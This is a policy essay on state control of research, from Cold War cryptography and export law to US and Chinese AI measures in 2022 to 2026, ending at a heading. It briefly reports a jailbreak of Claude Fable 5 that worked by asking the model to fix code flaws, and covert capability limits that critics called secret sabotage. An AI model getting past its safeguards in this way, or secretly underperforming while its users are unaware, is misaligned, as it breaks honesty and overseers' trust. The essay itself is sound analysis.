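The National Security Agency (NSA) makes and breaks codes for the American government. For decades, it and its predecessors had little trouble keeping their own methods secret. William Friedman, the government's leading cryptologist, invented cipher machines in the 1930s and 1940s. The government bought about $10 million worth of equipment based on them but forbade him to sell the ideas to anyone else. In 1956 Congress paid him $100,000 for the lost income. Six inventions from the 1930s, four of them Friedman's, were still under secrecy orders in 1980.

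By then banks and other businesses were sending money and records between computers, so they needed codes as well, and academics had begun to publish research on cryptography. The NSA feared that foreign governments would learn from this research how weak their own codes were, and that someone might publish the principles behind American codes. It had no general power over cryptography research, so it tried whatever other means of control it could find.

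The National Security Agency (NSA) first approached the main source of money for academic research, the National Science Foundation (NSF). Two NSA officials visited in April 1977 and suggested that a presidential directive gave their agency control of all cryptographic work. The NSF's lawyers had looked for a law granting such control two years earlier and found none. Before leaving, the visitors said they would have to get one passed.

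In April 1978 the NSA used the Invention Secrecy Act to have a secrecy order placed on a cipher device by George Davida, a professor in Wisconsin whose research the NSF had funded. After newspapers reported on the case, the NSA's director, Bobby Inman, called the order a bureaucratic error because the material was already public. He had personally approved another order that year, on a radio scrambler by Carl Nicolai and three colleagues, because his reviewers disagreed about it and he preferred to err on the side of security. Neither order was still in force in 1980, when the NSA had only seven, the newest from 1967.

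The NSA's authority to control cryptographic research under export law was also doubtful. American rules treated cipher equipment as a weapon and required a licence to send technical data about it abroad. In May 1978 Justice Department lawyers concluded that it was unconstitutional to use these rules to stop scientists from publishing their own cryptographic ideas, though they thought a narrower system of review might be constitutional. The NSA's director, Bobby Inman, thought the lawyers were wrong.

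Leonard Adleman was one of the three MIT researchers who published the method that Clifford Cocks had discovered in secret at GCHQ. In August 1980, the NSF told Adleman that it would not fund parts of his next project. Inman explained that the NSA wanted to pay for the work itself. Adleman refused the money because he feared that the NSA might classify his results and cut off his funding if he objected.

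Inman never got the AEC-like powers he wanted. In 1981 a group of academics and officials proposed that authors voluntarily show their papers to the NSA before publishing, but researchers remained free to ignore the agency's advice. The government had more success controlling products, and it restricted exports of strong encryption until about 2000, long after the research had become public.

### Open research and foreign colleagues

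Similar worries soon spread to the rest of science, because the Soviet Union was collecting American technology for its armed forces. The Defense Department and the NSF asked the National Academies to study the problem, under Dale Corson, a former president of Cornell University. The resulting report, *Scientific Communication and National Security* (1982), found that very little of the leakage came from universities and open publication. It concluded that the Soviet Union was unlikely to get much direct military benefit from American science in the near term, and noted that openness also gave Americans access to Soviet work.

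The National Academies' Corson panel proposed restricting unclassified university research only when all four of these conditions were met: the field was moving quickly from science to application, the technology had military uses, a leak would soon give the Soviet Union a significant benefit, and the United States was the only source of the information or any friendly countries that also had it guarded it equally well. The panel recommended considering classification for government-supported research that would clearly lead to military products in a short time, but noted that most universities refuse classified work.

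The White House's *National Policy on the Transfer of Scientific, Technical and Engineering Information* (1985), usually known as NSDD-189, adopted much of this. It covers fundamental research, meaning basic and applied science whose results researchers ordinarily publish. If federally funded research of this kind needs protection, the agency must classify it, and must consider doing so before awarding the money. Otherwise the results stay open. A university chemist with a grant to study electrolytes therefore knows before she starts whether her work is classified. The policy does not cover industrial development or company secrets, so it would not apply to developing the torpedo itself.

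NSDD-189 ends with an exception for restrictions "provided in applicable U.S. Statutes". *Continuing debate over science and secrecy* called this a loophole, since export law is a statute. The policy lasted anyway, and the Defense Department later reaffirmed it in a memorandum reproduced in AAU's *DOD Reaffirms that Fundamental Research Results Should be Unrestricted*. The policy burdened the government little and may have let some useful knowledge leak, but nobody can measure how much.

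Export law also covers conversations inside the United States. Under the deemed-export rule, showing controlled technical data or source code to a foreign national counts as an export to that person's home country. The Bureau of Export Administration's *Revisions to the Export Administration Regulations* (1994) wrote this rule into the regulations, though officials called it a long-standing interpretation. The bureau argued that there is no better way to pass on know-how than working side by side.

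An American company may hire an engineer from a country to which it can't freely export submarine technology, but it needs a licence before it shows her how it machines propeller blades. She can still read any published paper on propellers. According to the Bureau of Industry and Security's *Activities That Are Not Deemed Reexports*, fundamental research and work with public information need no licence. The licensing rule therefore mainly restricts companies' unpublished know-how, the kind that rivals find hardest to copy.

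A strict version of the rule would also drive away people the country needs. The Commerce Department later withdrew a proposed change to the rule and set up an advisory committee, acknowledging that foreign nationals make an "integral and critical" contribution to American fundamental research, according to the Federation of American Scientists.

### Paying weapons scientists

The collapse of the Soviet Union created a danger that its weapons scientists would take their knowledge to another country. The United States had no legal power over them, so it offered them work. With Russia, Japan and the European Union, it founded the International Science and Technology Center in Moscow. The centre was meant to help the scientists "redirect their talents to peaceful activities", according to the founding agreement, as quoted by the National Academies. A sister centre opened in Ukraine, and the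 US Energy Department ran its own programmes.

The scientists were cheap to employ. The National Academies reported that a mid-level researcher at a Russian institute earned about $100 a month, or $1,200 a year. By 2001, Congress had provided $227 million for the two centres, according to GAO's *State Department Oversight of Science Centers Program*. That was enough to pay about 190,000 such researchers for a year, though the grants also had to cover equipment and other costs.

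The National Research Council's *An Assessment of the International Science and Technology Center* (1996) concluded that the Moscow centre was improving international security. Auditors were more critical in 1999. According to Internet Scout's summary, they reported that some scientists in the Energy Department's programmes were still helping weapons programmes in Russia and elsewhere. The grants could take up part of a scientist's week but did not show what he did with the rest. One programme had also spent 63% of its money in the United States.

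It was also hard to know which scientists to pay. Government Executive's *GAO lashes U.S. effort to employ Russian weapons scientists* (2008) reported that much of the Energy Department's money had gone to people who claimed no weapons experience. In the cases auditors checked, about 15% of the scientists were born in 1970 or later, so they were 21 at most when the Soviet Union fell. GAO's *Nuclear Nonproliferation* notes that the department was by then funding 35 projects at 17 institutes that the State Department thought no longer needed help.

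The programmes may still have made a difference despite these failings. They were meant to prevent sales of expertise, and nobody can count the sales that would otherwise have happened. Paying young physicists at weapons institutes also made more sense than their age suggests, because they could learn weapons work there. Biologists posed a different difficulty, because research on dangerous germs maintains skills that can be used for either medicine or weapons.

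### When control lasted

Control seems to have been easier where research depended on a scarce material, or where the government was the only important customer.

| Research | Scarce material | Main customers | What happened |
|---|---|---|---|
| Atomic bombs | Enriched uranium or plutonium | Governments | The ideas spread, but few countries built bombs |
| Power reactors | Nuclear fuel | Electricity companies | Private firms gained access after eight years |
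| Cipher machines of the 1930s | None | Armed forces | Some designs stayed secret for over 40 years |
| Academic cryptography | None | Banks and other businesses | Researchers kept publishing |

When research requires a scarce material, inspectors can track that material. When the government is the only customer, it usually pays for the research too, so it can require secrecy in the contract, and few civilians lose a product they would have bought. Once businesses want the product, more people work on it without government money, and they have a reason to fight restrictions. Corson's panel at the National Academies had seen this happening. It warned that the government had lost its monopoly on new knowledge in some fields with both civilian and military uses, so classification and contract terms might no longer be enough.

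Several cases do not fit this pattern well. The first atomic bomb required a scarce material, had a single customer and was developed in wartime secrecy, yet the American monopoly lasted only four years. Centrifuge designs later reached Pakistan from a Dutch plant. Conversely, the secrecy order on Conductron's tiles held even though the tiles had commercial uses, and encryption exports stayed under control for years while demand from businesses grew. The Soviet scientists show that a single customer can keep researchers together only while it keeps paying them.

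The comparison is also biased towards failures, because it can't include secrets that the government has kept perfectly. Success also means different things in different cases. Controls on a cipher design work only if it stays secret, whereas nuclear controls can work by delaying a rival who already knows the theory. Judged by delay, controlling materials has worked better than controlling ideas, but most of the evidence comes from one country and one unusually dangerous technology. AI research depends on scarce chips, but its products sell mainly to civilians. In the earlier cases, scarce inputs made control easier and civilian markets made it harder.

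## What governments have done about AI research capacity, 2022 to 2026

AI research depends on scarce chips, so the United States began in October 2022 by restricting which ones China could buy. By November 2026 it was also restricting which ones China could rent. In between, it wrote and then abandoned a rule on model weights, and for 18 days in June 2026 it required a licence before any foreigner could use two of Anthropic's models. China's government intervened to undo an American company's purchase of an AI start-up.

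Of these measures, only the Genesis Mission has faster research as its stated purpose. For the others, we have to compare what officials controlled with the reasons they gave.

| Date | Measure | What it affects | Main ground given |
|---|---|---|---|
| From October 2022 | US licences for advanced chips and chipmaking machines | Chips | Chinese weapons, military AI and surveillance |
| January 2025, never enforced | US licences for chips worldwide and for some model weights | Chips, model weights | Weapons, cyberattacks, the American lead |
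| November 2025 | Genesis Mission (US) | Government computers, data and research results | Faster science, national security |
| March 2026 | Pentagon's "supply chain risk" label on Anthropic | Use by the military and its contractors | Security of military supplies |
| June 2026 | US licence order on two Anthropic models | Access, including by the company's own staff | Cyber |
| 2026 | China's order to unwind Meta's purchase of Manus | Ownership, people and know-how | Rules on foreign investment and technology exports |
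| November 2026 | US licences for chips that China rents abroad | Access to computing power | Evasion of the chip controls |

### Chips as a target and as a bargaining counter

The *Framework for Artificial Intelligence Diffusion* (2025), a rule from the Commerce Department's export control agency, the Bureau of Industry and Security, gives the reasons for the first controls on AI chips. Chinese forces could use AI to plan operations, run autonomous weapons and jam radar, and the state could use it to watch its citizens. The chips could also improve the calculations used to design and test weapons, including weapons of mass destruction. This last reason is about research, which officials therefore had in mind from the beginning, but as one of several military uses of chips.

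The Bureau tightened the controls in each of the next two years. In 2023 it changed the technical limits and extended the controls to companies headquartered in China, wherever they operated. In December 2024 it added high-bandwidth memory, which AI chips need in large amounts, and some chip-design software. In all these rules, the Bureau assumed that even a small number of chips could help a hostile army. In January 2025 it also began to worry about large numbers of chips in friendlier countries, because a big enough cluster could train a leading AI model. Controlling large clusters is much closer to controlling research capacity itself, since a cluster isn't tied to any particular weapon.

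The Trump administration then used some of its controls to bargain with China. In autumn 2025 the Bureau of Industry and Security (2025) extended its trade blacklist to any company at least half owned by companies already on it. Six weeks later it suspended the change for a year. According to the law firm Squire Patton Boggs (2025), China in return suspended its new worldwide controls on rare earths and agreed to license exports of gallium, germanium and other materials to American users.

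In January 2026 the US Commerce Department set conditions for selling China some fairly advanced chips, such as Nvidia's H200. Shipments of a chip to China can't exceed half of its shipments to customers in the United States, and production for China can't use factory capacity that American customers need (Federal Register, 2026).

That rule lets China keep adding to its research capacity. By the rough formula for converting computing power into time, a twofold advantage gives a lead of only about three months. The actual American advantage would stay larger than twofold, because American companies can also buy better chips that China can't. Still, the cap does more to protect American customers' priority in buying chips than to limit what China can do with the chips it buys.

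### The rule on model weights

The January 2025 rule also created the first general American control on model weights. It required a licence to export the weights of the most advanced closed models, those trained with at least 10^26 calculations. The Bureau reasoned that a thief could instantly send stolen weights anywhere, so it mattered to the United States where companies stored them, even in allied countries.

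The rule divided the world into three groups. Companies in 18 allied countries and territories could buy advanced chips with few formalities. China and other countries under an American arms embargo stayed under the existing strict rules. Every other country received a chip allowance for 2025 to 2027, and trusted data centres had ways to get more. The Bureau intended the allowances to be enough to develop any AI model "short of the frontier".

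The rule added no restrictions on using American models through apps and other online services, so people in all three groups could continue to do so. It also exempted open-weight models. A chemist in a middle-group country could therefore ask the best American model about electrolytes, even though her government would have had trouble building a cluster to train an equally good one. Of all the American measures, this one came closest to treating research capacity as the asset, because it limited access to the means of producing leading AI while letting most of the world use the results.

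The Bureau cited the danger that AI would help amateurs make chemical or biological weapons and support cyberattacks. It also quoted the law behind export controls, under which national security requires American leadership in science, technology, engineering and manufacturing. That definition makes an economic lead a security interest, so we can't tell from the legal grounds alone whether officials cared more about economics or security.

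The Commerce Department announced on 13 May 2025, two days before exporters had to comply, that it would withdraw the rule. According to the research company Kharon, the department said the rule would have stifled innovation and damaged relations with dozens of countries by giving them second-tier status. Nvidia had also objected to the rule. At the same time, according to Nextgov's *Commerce rescinds Biden-era AI export controls* (2025), the department said that using Huawei's Ascend AI chips anywhere in the world would violate American export controls, and promised a warning about using American chips to train Chinese models.

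The replacement took much longer. According to Chemical Facility Security News' *BIS Withdraws AI Action Plan Final Rule* (2026), the Bureau sent a new rule to the White House for review on 26 February 2026 and withdrew it about two weeks later. The old rule stayed on the books, unenforced, until November. Officials had rejected it because of the burden on allies and industry, but they had not decided that access to leading models was unimportant, as Anthropic learned in June.

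### The June 2026 licence order

Anthropic released Claude Fable 5 and Claude Mythos 5 on 9 June. Both use the same underlying model, which the company describes as better at finding and exploiting software flaws than all but the most skilled human experts. It released Fable 5 to the public with strong safeguards and gave Mythos 5, which had fewer safeguards, only to a small group of partners for defensive work.

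Researchers at Amazon then reported a way to "jailbreak" Fable 5, or get it to do something its safeguards are supposed to block. Rasser (2026) recounts in *America Needs an Off-Ramp Between Doing Nothing and Shutting AI Down* that Amazon's chief executive, Andy Jassy, passed the findings to Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent. About a day later, on the afternoon of Friday 12 June, Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick wrote to Dario Amodei. Anthropic now needed a licence to provide either model to any foreign person anywhere.

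The order covered Anthropic's own foreign employees, many of whom used the models in their work, according to Axios' *How Amazon and the White House ended Anthropic's Fable* (2026). It took effect immediately, and Anthropic had no reliable way to check customers' nationality in real time, so the company shut both models down for everyone, including Americans.

#### The two accounts

The government never published a detailed case. According to CyberScoop, the administration was alarmed by Amazon's claim, in a report, to have unlocked Fable's cyber capabilities. There is a reasonable argument for acting on that claim, because if only the safeguards kept the public from using a very capable hacking tool, a flaw in them could give anyone access, and a full investigation might have taken too long. Anthropic itself thought that someone would probably eventually find a jailbreak that unlocked a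 wide range of dangerous abilities.

The company argued that this one did not do that. Anthropic's *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access to Fable 5* (2026), published the same day, objects that the letter gave no specific details and that officials had offered only verbal evidence. As the company understood it, the technique was to ask Fable to read some code and fix its flaws, and it had found only a few minor flaws that were already known.

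Anthropic's *Redeploying Fable 5* (2026) also acknowledges that, in one case, Fable produced code that demonstrated how to exploit a flaw. But every model Anthropic tested, including its small Haiku 4.5, could produce the same demonstration. Several less capable models also found all the same flaws, including Kimi K2.7, from a Chinese developer.

Anthropic ran these tests itself and had an obvious interest in the result, but other researchers with the report could repeat them cheaply. Katie Moussouris, an outside expert who runs the security company Luta Security and had read the report, told Axios that the government's response seemed "way out of line" with the findings. If the tests are right, the order kept almost nothing from a Chinese hacker, who could have used Kimi instead.

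Nationality was also an odd basis for the order. A jailbreak works equally well for an American criminal, whom the order as written would have allowed to use Fable. Officials seem to have used export controls because those were the powers they had, and export controls restrict access by country.

#### How it ended

Anthropic trained a new classifier, a smaller AI system that checks requests, and says it blocks Amazon's technique more than 99% of the time. The classifier also makes Fable refuse more harmless coding requests. On 26 June the government let some American organisations use Mythos 5 again. It lifted the controls on 30 June, and Anthropic restored public access to Fable the next day.

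Anthropic also promised to give government evaluators earlier access to models that advance capabilities relevant to national security, to report serious jailbreaks quickly, and to set aside significant computing power for government testing and research. The last promise gives the state some research capacity of its own without a licence or a purchase. Anthropic calls these commitments voluntary and says they build on earlier work with the government, but it made them while the government controlled access to the company's best products.

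The order began as a response to a cyber threat, but when Lutnick lifted the controls, he publicly cited national advantage. In a post quoted in Enterprise AI World's *Anthropic Enables the Redeployment of Claude Fable 5 and Mythos 5*, he wrote that officials had worked with the company to "strengthen America's leadership in AI".

The government took a milder step with OpenAI, asking it to limit the release of GPT-5.6 to vetted partners, according to DW. OpenAI may have found the request hard to refuse because a competitor had just lost its best models for more than two weeks.

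#### Is a prompt an export?

The US government relied on the Export Control Reform Act of 2018 and on the deemed-export rule, which treats showing controlled technology to a foreigner as sending it abroad. According to a *Harvard Law Review* blog post that Rasser cites, these rules are hard to apply when a foreigner queries a model on an American server, because the user receives the model's answer but not the model itself.

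The government could reply that an engineer who shows a foreign colleague how to machine a propeller blade also sends no machine abroad. This comparison is weak unless the model's answer itself contains something the law controls. The colleague learns the controlled technique, while a Fable customer never sees the weights and usually learns nothing about how the model works.

Legion LegalTech, an Anthropic customer, sued on 23 June, arguing that the order exceeded any legal authority the government could claim. Commerce lifted the controls a week later, but in late July Rasser still considered the legal question unsettled. In *AI Company Anthropic Suspends Access to Claude Fable 5, Claude Mythos 5* (2026), the law firm Greenberg Traurig calls the order an escalation and advises companies to consider whether they need to check their users' nationality.

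#### The Pentagon's earlier dispute

Anthropic was already in a dispute with the Pentagon because it had objected to contract language that would have let the Pentagon use Claude for mass surveillance and autonomous weapons. In March 2026 the Pentagon labelled the company a "supply chain risk", which limits the use of its products by military agencies and defence contractors. In June, Defence Secretary Pete Hegseth refused to change the label, and Fortune (2026) reported that a court case was unresolved.

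Rasser thinks an objective observer could conclude that personal animosity played a part in the June order, and says some people would call it retaliation, though his argument doesn't depend on this. The Amazon report offers another explanation for the timing, and both could be true.

The Pentagon pushed Anthropic, a leading American developer, out of military work, and three months later the Commerce Department decided that the company's models were too sensitive for foreigners. The Pentagon wanted to decide how the military could use Claude, and Commerce wanted to decide who could use it at all, but neither was trying to direct Anthropic's research. This fits poorly with a simple version of Conclusion B, in which a state secures research capacity because it wants to use it.

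### Chips that China rents

American export controls stopped Chinese companies from buying the best chips, but apparently not from renting time on them abroad. National Law Review's *BIS Buys a New Toaster* (2026) describes how Malaysia, Singapore, Indonesia and Thailand became some of the largest importers of AI chips, far out of proportion to their economies. The Institute for Progress estimates that remote access could supply a quarter of China's AI computing capacity by the end of 2026, according to a Nikkei Asia report cited in Singh's *US moves to restrict China's remote access to AI chips*.

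A new rule took effect on 19 November. As National Law Review's *BIS Targets Remote Access to Advanced Computing* (2026) explains, suppliers need a licence if they know their chips are going to a data centre, anywhere in the world, that will give a Chinese company access to more than 12 million units of "total processing performance". The rule also covers customers from other countries under an American arms embargo. A foreign data centre can also need permission for chips it already owns if it starts renting them to such customers.

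The unit is roughly a chip's peak speed, in trillions of operations a second, multiplied by the length in bits of the numbers it works on. An Nvidia H100 manages about 1,980 trillion operations a second on 8-bit numbers, so:

12,000,000 / (1,980 × 8) ≈ 760 chips

The Vanguard USA's *BIS Rule Targets Remote Access to US AI Chips Abroad* (2026), citing TechCrunch, also gives a limit of about 750 chips. The engineers who flew to Malaysia with suitcases of data used about 300 servers. At the usual eight chips per server, they had about 2,400 chips, roughly three times the limit if the chips were the type the 750 figure refers to.

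The limit applies to a single data centre, or to several that share their work. Training a large model requires thousands of closely connected chips, so the rule should make that harder. Running separate copies of a finished model doesn't require such close connections. On one reading of the rule, a Chinese company could still rent 700 chips in each of several unconnected centres and use them all to design batteries or propellers. The rule seems better suited to slowing the development of Chinese models than to limiting research done with them.

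The limit doesn't apply to the systems that shops and social media companies use to recommend products and posts, so the Bureau wasn't trying to stop Chinese companies from renting computers in general. The rule also covers rented chips that someone else uses to train or supply models for a restricted company, according to Jones Day's *United States Imposes License Requirements On Remote Access To Significant Computing Power* (2026).

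The Bureau had earlier advised that renting out computing power wasn't an export, because the provider ships nothing to the customer. It had also supported a bill to extend its powers to remote access, which suggested that it didn't already have them. WilmerHale's *US Government Restricts Remote Access To Advanced AI Chips* (2026) describes the rule as an apparent expansion of the Bureau's authority. The Bureau now maintains that renting to China broke the rules all along, or at least since 2023, a position that companies following its earlier advice would not have expected.

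The new rule doesn't settle the argument over Fable, though. It controls American chips that have physically gone abroad and how their owners later use them, whereas Fable stayed on Anthropic's servers.

The administration was divided over the rule. The Bureau of Industry and Security's *BIS Issues Rule Addressing Remote Access to American Super Intelligence Technology* (2026) states, unusually, that the Treasury and the National Security Council directed and wrote the rule. ("Super intelligence" is President Trump's preferred name for AI.) Hindustan Times' *US tightens AI chip export restrictions ahead of Trump's visit to China* cites CNN's sources as saying that Commerce had resisted the restrictions for some time, but gave way after a dispute over Megaspeed, a Singapore company that American officials suspect of diverting Nvidia chips to China.

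Chris McGuire of the Council on Foreign Relations called the rule the first good-faith attempt in a year and a half to close loopholes in the export controls. Its effect will depend on enforcement by the department that resisted it. The rule also requires licences for chips going to Indonesia, Malaysia, Singapore, Thailand and Brazil, with an exception for American companies. This requirement restores a small part of the wider licensing system that Commerce dropped in 2025 as too bureaucratic, although the rule also formally abolished that system.

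### New bodies with few powers

In late September 2026, the heads of leading technology companies signed a voluntary accord at the White House, agreeing to internal controls and outside auditors. A few days later, Associated Press' *Trump names national intelligence director Jay Clayton* (2026) reported that the administration had created a "Super Intelligence Force" to coordinate federal work on AI and keep the United States ahead. The force, one of several bodies the administration set up that autumn, includes the chairman of the Federal Trade Commission and the Pentagon's chief technology officer, Emil Michael, who had publicly called Amodei a liar during the dispute over Claude.

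On 5 November the Justice Department started a task force on AI. Engadget's *DOJ just launched something called the Super Intelligence Task Force* (2026) describes the task force's job as protecting American AI from foreign states, international criminal groups and fraudsters.

The accord isn't binding, so it doesn't count as state control. The officials on the two task forces already have considerable powers, but neither announcement gave them more. Putting the head of American intelligence in charge suggests that the White House sees AI partly as a security matter. However, the Force's declared purpose is to keep the country's lead and improve Americans' lives, which is broad enough to include almost any government action.

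### The Genesis Mission

In November 2025, President Trump signed an executive order launching the Genesis Mission, the American measure most clearly about AI-automated research. It funds such research instead of restricting it. The order directs the Energy Department to link its laboratories' supercomputers and scientific data into one platform, train AI models on the data, use AI agents to test hypotheses, and look into robotic laboratories where AI can direct the experiments. The department hopes to double the productivity of American research within a decade.

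The Mission's fields include critical materials, biotechnology, fusion and semiconductors. The Energy Department is also responsible for nuclear weapons, and its laboratories include Los Alamos, whose scientists had asked for an AI factory for defence science. The Mission is therefore the closest current policy comes to a single computing centre for both civilian and military research. The order lists energy, economic growth and national security together as reasons for the Mission.

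It also deals with research output, which the export controls on AI mostly don't cover. It calls for policies on who owns and may sell inventions that come from AI-directed experiments, and requires outside partners to follow classification and export rules. This resembles the older practice of attaching conditions to government money, and the conditions don't apply to companies that take no part in the Mission.

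In December 2025, the department announced agreements with 24 organisations, including Google, OpenAI and Anthropic. Within three months, the Pentagon labelled Anthropic a supply-chain risk.

### China

China has fewer advanced chips to withhold, so its most visible intervention was in the sale of a company. In December 2025, Meta agreed to buy Manus, a company founded by Chinese engineers that had moved to Singapore and become known for AI agents that carry out long tasks. China's commerce ministry said in January 2026 that it would examine whether the deal complied with Chinese rules on technology exports and foreign investment, and the authorities later ordered the companies to undo it.

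Manus had built its agents largely on other companies' models, including Claude, and had no leading model of its own or large stock of chips. Meta would have gained a product, its customers and the people who knew how to build it, so the order looks like an attempt to keep skills and methods from going to an American company. But the government might equally have wanted to discourage other start-ups from moving to Singapore and selling themselves to Americans, even if Manus itself mattered little.

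Chinese officials have also reportedly talked to AI developers about controlling exports of their technology. Any resulting rules would be difficult to apply to open-weight models, because the government can't recall files that people already have. According to Singh's account of the Nikkei report, developers in China also worry that Washington might ban their open models in the United States.

China's rare-earth controls were probably a stronger measure than either of these, and have so far brought it more success than controlling its own AI. They restricted materials the United States needs for magnets, electronics and weapons, not AI research itself, and they led Washington to suspend part of its blacklist.

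### What the measures leave out

Richards and Arrington (2026), in *When Intelligence Becomes a Strategic Asset*, judge that the most advanced AI systems are now viewed as strategic national assets rather than commercial software. Official language supports this judgment, but the measures mostly control who can obtain chips and models and put few limits on what American developers do with their own.

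Anthropic's promises about testing before release, made after the June order, apply to models that it intends to release widely. But a company may get the most research out of a model before anyone outside can use it, or from one that it never releases. OpenAI's 722 mathematics manuscripts came from an unreleased model, and the acceleration that METR found at Anthropic came from work inside the company.

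The licence order affected work inside Anthropic, but only because foreign researchers there needed a licence to use Fable 5 and Mythos 5. The order did not stop an American colleague from using a thousand copies of Mythos to develop its successor. If officials had been worried about AI R&D automation, they would have asked what the models were doing, and the researchers' nationality would have mattered much less.

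One company, Anthropic, briefly tried to limit the use of AI for AI research. It released Claude Fable 5 with hidden limits on the model's capabilities, and AI researchers and developers accused it of "secret sabotage". Goldman (2026), in *Anthropic walks back covert capability limits on Claude Fable 5*, reported the company's retreat on 10 June, two days before the government's order. Anthropic said the restrictions did not affect the vast majority of coding and machine-learning work. Such limits can slow competitors and outsiders without slowing the company that sets them.

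A California law in force since January 2026 comes closer to filling the gap. It requires the largest developers to send officials summaries of their assessments of catastrophic risk from using their models internally. The law is a safety measure and doesn't limit the work itself. Officials also wouldn't learn from the summaries whether a company had gained a year on its competitors or made a discovery with military value, such as a quieter propeller.

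An American company with its own chips could therefore train a model, keep it off the market and run a hundred thousand copies of it as researchers. None of the federal measures described here would require the company to ask permission if it kept the computers in the United States and hired only Americans to supervise the work.

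## Whether the research channel leads to state control, and of what kind

Conclusion B is that governments will take control of AI research capacity, but this doesn't follow from premises 1 to 4 alone. Armed forces also depend on jet fuel, software and boots, and governments mostly buy these from private companies. The argument still needs a reason why a navy that wanted a quieter torpedo couldn't simply pay a company to design one with its AI.

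### Three pure cases

If AI research could produce only weapons, keeping it secret would do little harm to the civilian economy, because companies such as carmakers have no use for a torpedo design. The government would want to be the only buyer so that nobody sold the designs abroad, but it wouldn't need to own the companies that produced them. Private companies build American submarines under contracts and laws that limit whom they can employ, what they can publish and who else can buy.

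If AI-automated research had only economic value, the government would want everyone to use it. A battery maker without access would make worse batteries, and the country would gain little from restricting access, except perhaps by slowing a foreign competitor.

The research channel gives a government reasons for both secrecy and wide use, because it can gain by guarding the system that makes discoveries while letting most of the discoveries spread. Seed companies do something similar when they sell farmers hybrid seed but keep the parent plants. The harvested grain doesn't breed true, so farmers have to buy new seed the next year. A country could likewise sell batteries, or even battery designs, and keep the weights of the model that developed them. Distillation weakens this strategy because it lets others train a similar model on the original model's outputs.

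| AI's value | Research capacity | Results | Likely control |
|---|---|---|---|
| Only military | Closed | Secret | Secrecy rules and a single buyer |
| Only economic | Open | Widely sold | Ordinary business law |
| Through research | Guarded | Mostly sold, some secret | Guards on the capacity and a way to sort the results |

Governments will disagree about which row they are in. A government that holds the dominance doctrine described by Amadori and colleagues would close off nearly all research, because it believes a rival's lead would mean defeat. One that holds the replacement doctrine expects no decisive weapon and would close off very little. Many experts hedge between the doctrines, and a government that did the same would probably end up in the bottom row. It would then have to decide which results to keep secret, since the same computing centre produces both the battery and the propeller.

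### A thousand years of research a day

Suppose a company owns a computing centre that does a thousand researcher-years of work every day, as much as 365,000 human researchers, and sells time on it to hospitals, carmakers and the navy. Suppose also, for simplicity, that each researcher-year yields one result worth writing down.

Officials can't classify a discovery before it exists, and nobody knows in advance which of the centre's thousand daily results will have military uses. Officials can only control who uses the centre, which questions it can be used to answer, or what happens to the results.

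Controlling publication could do little harm if officials sorted the results well. If the American government kept results secret at the same rate as patent applications, it would withhold only 30 to 80 of the centre's 365,000 results each year, but officials would have to pick these out from the rest. Suppose they copied the old rule for nuclear research and kept every result secret until they had cleared it. If they cleared 100 of each day's 1,000 results, about 330,000 would be waiting after a year, and these might include a cancer drug.

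An AI reviewer could work through the queue much faster. If it caught 99% of the sensitive results and wrongly held back 1% of the harmless ones, it would delay about 3,650 harmless results a year to stop about 80 sensitive ones. Medicine and industry could tolerate those delays, but the government might not accept the reviewer's errors, because it would also miss about one sensitive result a year, and releasing a recipe for a more contagious virus even once could cause serious harm. The reviewer would probably do worst with discoveries whose military use nobody had thought of yet.

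Restricting access works before any discovery exists, but it also blocks harmless questions. If 40 of a hospital's 100 cancer researchers were foreign and couldn't get a licence, they would have to work at the old speed. A carmaker with engineers in several countries could lose even more. During the June 2026 licence order, Anthropic had to shut out its American customers as well. Access rules also don't stop an approved user from making a dangerous discovery by accident and publishing it.

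Restrictions on questions can be much more precise. Fist, Khan and colleagues (2026) make 23 proposals in *How Should the US Prepare for Increasingly Automated AI R&D?*, written for the Institute for Progress. One is to test stricter access rules for the small part of pathogen data that is most open to misuse. They also cite research in which developers removed a tiny share of a model's training data, which left the model without strong skills in dangerous virology but no worse at unrelated work. Such limits would mainly hinder vaccine researchers who study the same viruses. Similar limits on hacking would hinder software companies that need to find flaws in their own products.

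A harmless research question can have a militarily sensitive answer. For example, wind-farm owners would like turbine blades that don't interfere with air traffic radar, and a coating that achieved this might also interest designers of stealth aircraft.

| What officials control | Cost to medicine | Cost to industry | What gets through |
|---|---|---|---|
| Access | High: whole teams may lose the tool | High: foreign staff and customers lose it | Accidental discoveries by approved users |
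| Questions | Low, except for vaccine research | Low, except for software security | Sensitive answers to harmless questions |
| Publication, after officials clear each result | Very high: every result waits | Very high: every result waits | Leaks |
| Publication, with an AI reviewer | Low: one result in 100 waits | Low: one result in 100 waits | About one sensitive result a year |

A government that wanted medicines as well as secrets would probably guard the model weights, let most people use the model, and restrict questions and results only in a few fields such as virology and code-breaking. The company could do all this under government rules, but officials would then have to trust its records or inspect them.

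Checking from outside would be harder. Fist and colleagues suggest that meters on a data centre's power supply could help distinguish training a model from running one. But a model designing a torpedo would probably draw power much like one designing a battery. Such verification methods are immature, and by some optimistic counts barely 50 people worldwide work on them.

### From guards to ownership

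The table ranks six instruments by how far the state reaches into a company's work.

| Instrument | What the state gains | What would justify it |
|---|---|---|
| Security requirements | Rivals find it harder to steal model weights | Premises 1 and 4, with either 2 or 3 |
| Licensing | A say over who gets chips, weights or access | Premises 1, 3 and 4 |
| Contracts with priority access | Its own questions go first | Premises 1 and 3 |
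| Embedded officials | Knowledge of unreleased models and results | Premises 1 and 3 |
| Joint project | Pooled chips and shared direction of research | Premises 1 and 3, with a large lead at stake |
| Ownership | Full command of the centre | The same, and evidence that the other five have failed |

If premise 2 is true and much of AI's economic value comes through research, a government has more to protect, but it also loses more by closing the centre.

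The case for security requirements is the strongest, because they take little away from honest users. According to Fist and colleagues, AI companies can't currently stop a well-resourced state from stealing their model weights. They cite RAND's estimate that a highly secure data centre would cost $37–50 million as a proof of concept and $277–345 million at a larger scale. A single rack of the most advanced AI servers can cost more than $3 million, so the larger facility would cost about as much as 100 racks, which seems a modest price for protecting a leading model. But the estimate is for a centre that runs finished models, so it leaves out the cost of protecting the experiments and training that produce them.

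Licensing protects a lead only while the lead lasts. In August 2026 Fist and colleagues estimated that Chinese organisations would have models as capable as Claude Mythos by the end of the year, which gave the United States about four months to prepare. They also think better policy could extend the American lead from about eight months to more than two years. Stopping distillation might add seven months, according to an industry estimate they use. Raising the American advantage in computing power from tenfold to a hundredfold would add about 11 more, by the rough formula for converting computing power into time. The lead would reach the resulting 26 months only if both policies worked about as well as anyone hopes.

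A government can therefore help make premise 4 true. Controls may lengthen the lead, and a longer lead gives the government more reason to keep the controls.

#### Buying access

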